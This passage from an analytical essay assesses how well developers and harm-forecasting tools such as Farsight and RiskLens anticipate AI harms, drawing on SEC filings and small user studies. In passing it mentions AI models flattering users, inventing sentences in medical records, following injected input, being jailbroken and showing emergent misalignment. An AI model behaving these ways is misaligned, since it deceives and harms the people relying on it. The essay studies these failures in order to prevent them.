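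Rao and colleagues also didn't check whether anyone had written down a risk before the matching incident happened. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) did check, in *Whose Risks Count?*, using the reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They matched each of 1,901 incidents with filings made before and after it by the companies that had provided or deployed the AI system. In 45 percent of cases, the company had already disclosed that type of risk, and in 50 percent it still hadn't disclosed it by its next regular filing.

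The filings covered 67 percent of system failures but only 2 percent of harms to society at large. One harm they did not cover came from a change to Google's search algorithms in November 2024, which cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent.

A company's silence is weak evidence of poor foresight, because the SEC requires it to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important. A match can also be weak evidence of foresight, since almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI. The filings are better evidence of how companies respond to incidents. Of the 1,049 incidents whose type the company had not disclosed, only 99 (9 percent) led it to disclose that type by its next regular filing.

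### Longer lists or better forecasts

Several groups have built software to help developers imagine harms before release. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that takes a planned use of AI and generates examples of how it could harm different groups of people, based on common ways AI systems misbehave. According to *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024), Buçinca and colleagues evaluated the program by interviewing researchers in responsible AI. These researchers can judge whether an example is useful or plausible, but not whether the harm will happen.

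Wang and colleagues tested their own tool, Farsight, in a controlled experiment. Farsight appears beside the window where a developer writes a prompt. It shows news reports about related incidents, and a language model suggests possible uses, the people they might affect and the harms they might cause.

The 42 participants, all Google employees, first spent up to ten minutes listing possible harms of a program that summarises emails. Then they examined a program that detects toxic text, using either Farsight, a simpler version of Farsight, or a written guide based on existing methods. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summariser without any help. Farsight users listed an average of 2.4 more harms in this last task than in the first, and users of the simpler version listed 3 more, while users of the guide listed slightly fewer. Practice alone can't explain the gains, because all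 three groups had the same practice.

It is much less clear whether the additional harms were worth listing. Seven raters, four of them co-authors of the paper, judged how likely and how severe the harms were, and their ratings did not change significantly with any of the aids. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that quality stayed the same. But the raters hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ratings this noisy could easily hide a real fall or improvement in quality.

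More encouragingly, participants changed how they worked. At first, most started from ways the model could fail. After using Farsight, more started from who would use the program and for what. Past forecasters needed this kind of help, because they were much worse at naming settings and victims than at naming causes. Wang and colleagues tested participants only once, straight after they had used the tool, so nobody knows whether the habit lasted.

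Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, use past incidents more systematically. Their program compares a new product with a collection that now holds 2,034 incidents and shows the most relevant ones. In the original version, each incident gets a score of

σ(Σβᵢmᵢ + βₜs + b)

where mᵢ is 1 if the product and the incident match on feature i, such as the technology or the type of user, and 0 if they don't. There are eight such features. The similarity of the two descriptions is s, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The weights βᵢ and βₜ and the constant b come from training on product–incident pairs that GPT-4o had rated for relevance.

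Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4o compare RiskLens's choices with those of a program that used only the similarity of the descriptions. GPT-4o rated RiskLens's choice better in 212 of 246 comparisons. For an email marketing tool, RiskLens found a case about AI-written phishing emails, whereas the simpler program found one about Amazon's Alexa suggesting a dangerous challenge. RiskLens may have won partly because it had learned from GPT-4o's own ratings of the training pairs. A human rater agreed with GPT-4o on 86 percent of 50 sampled comparisons, but that rater was a co-author.

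RiskLens did almost as well on products from the following twenty months, winning 85 percent of 150 comparisons. GPT-4o again judged only whether an incident seemed relevant to a product. Nobody checked whether the product later caused a similar harm, so the result doesn't show that RiskLens can predict harms. In a separate study, 21 people rated their own risk assessment plans more highly after using RiskLens. The study had no control group, so they might have been just as satisfied with a second attempt made without RiskLens.

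A tool can also narrow the search for new hazards. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) describes an assistant instructed to put every new risk into one of DeepMind's six categories, none of which suits emergent misalignment. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) warns that biases in a language model's training data may affect which harms it suggests. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* tries to add variety by training models on news coverage. It assesses the harms they suggest for coherence, structure, relevance and plausibility, but a harm can meet all four criteria and never occur.

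Paper forms have had little testing either. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) describes a classroom study in which teams each filled in one of three prominent forms for a hypothetical chatbot. It concluded that such forms could help people imagine harms, but because the chatbot was hypothetical, nobody could later check whether those harms occurred.

None of these trials compared the harms people listed with what happened afterwards, so they don't show that any of the tools improves forecasts. A longer list may be better or worse, and counting its entries doesn't show which. Suppose a product will cause four kinds of harm, and a developer lists six possible harms, two of them correctly. A tool then adds three more. If none of the three occurs, the developer has still foreseen only half of the harms, and the correct share of the list has fallen from 33 to 22 percent. If two of them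 occur, the developer has foreseen all four, and 44 percent of the list is correct.

Researchers could use existing data to properly test a tool for predicting harms. They could give it only information from before 2024, ask it to list possible harms from products launched that year, and compare its lists with the incidents recorded since. The language model inside the tool would also have to date from before 2024, because a later model's training data might include the harms it is supposed to predict.

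### What each method would have caught

Reasoning from the training objective is probably the way to find new hazards that takes the least work. A developer asks what unwanted behaviour would score well. For the thumbs-up signal that OpenAI added to GPT-4o's training, the obvious answer is flattery. Asking this would not have revealed prompt injection, which depends on who writes the input.

Security engineers routinely ask who can send input to a program, so one who spent an afternoon with a GPT-3 product in 2021 might well have found prompt injection. Østergaard recognised the risk of delusions after trying ChatGPT himself. Both examples suggest that developers should let outside experts use a product instead of only asking them to comment on a list of known risks. But drawing on other professions would not have revealed emergent misalignment, since none of them knew about it.

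Experiments on how training generalises would have caught emergent misalignment with a few dozen questions on subjects unrelated to the training. If a model gives misaligned answers 6 percent of the time, as GPT-4o did on the team's fixed list, and each answer is independent, the chance of seeing at least one in n answers is

1 − 0.94ⁿ

Ten answers give a 46 percent chance, and 48 give 95 percent. Some questions should also resemble the training data, because a model can behave well until a familiar subject comes up. These experiments would not have caught the use of nudify apps on schoolgirls in Almendralejo, because the apps worked as intended.

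Releasing a model to a limited group first lets outsiders find hazards the staff missed. Users jailbroke ChatGPT within two days of its launch, so even a short trial with a few thousand users would very probably have exposed the jailbreaks before the public release. It would not have revealed delusions that take months to develop. A trial also helps only if the developer looks at the right evidence. OpenAI tried the sycophantic GPT-4o on a small group first, but those users seemed to like it.

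Reports from users and clinicians are better suited to slow and rare harms. If psychiatric wards had routinely asked patients about chatbots, and developers had given clinicians a way to report cases, they would probably have discovered chatbot-linked delusions sooner. But people can only report harms they notice. If Whisper invents a sentence in a patient's medical record, the patient may never see it, and a doctor who reads it later has no reason to doubt it.

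Asking people to predict a result before they see it rarely uncovers a hazard directly. It can show where experts' expectations are wrong, as the survey on emergent misalignment did, and it makes early doubts harder to dismiss. In April 2025, before anyone saw the results of the user trial, OpenAI could have asked its testers what they expected the update to do to users and what would justify cancelling it. Their unease would then have been a forecast OpenAI could check, and harder to treat as a matter of taste. This method would have missed prompt injection in 2021, because nobody was planning an experiment on it.

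These methods miss different hazards, so a developer who already uses one well would probably gain more from adding a second than from applying the first more thoroughly.

### Finding a hazard and having to act on it

A sceptic could say that developers already find more hazards than they act on. OpenAI knew about sycophancy but had no release test for it. It also let a cyber test of its agents continue after an early warning, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

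Better foresight may achieve little on its own if developers rarely act on the hazards they identify. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers identify 60 percent of hazards in time and act on 20 percent of those, preventing 12 percent of all hazards. Identifying 90 percent would raise this only to 18 percent, whereas acting on 60 percent of the hazards they already identify would raise it to 36 percent.

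Several participants in the Farsight trial similarly complained that the tool gave them no way to prevent the harms it listed, and one felt anxious and disappointed as a result. Another warned that people have an "empathy quota", so worrying about one harm might displace more useful work on another.

But lawmakers can't require developers to act on a hazard that nobody has identified. In 2021, for example, no legislature could have required companies to test for prompt injection. The chatbot laws in New York and California cover suicidal thoughts, a danger with a long public record, but require no tests for delusions, which psychiatrists began to document much later.

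The kind of duty also matters. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that injuries in US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They also cite a published audit that found unequal error rates in several AI systems, after which the companies reduced the differences. In both cases, the public could see a measured result.

Requiring companies only to list their risks seems less effective. After the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies disclosed the risk regardless of how exposed they were, and their disclosures became a poorer guide to later breaches. A law requiring AI developers to list possible harms could easily produce copied paragraphs like those that fill the model cards on Hugging Face.

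A rule requiring developers to run a particular test and publish the score before release would be harder to satisfy with copied text. In April 2025, such a rule could have made OpenAI measure sycophancy with tests that researchers had published by 2023. But developers would soon train their models to do well on any required test, so regulators would have to keep changing the questions.
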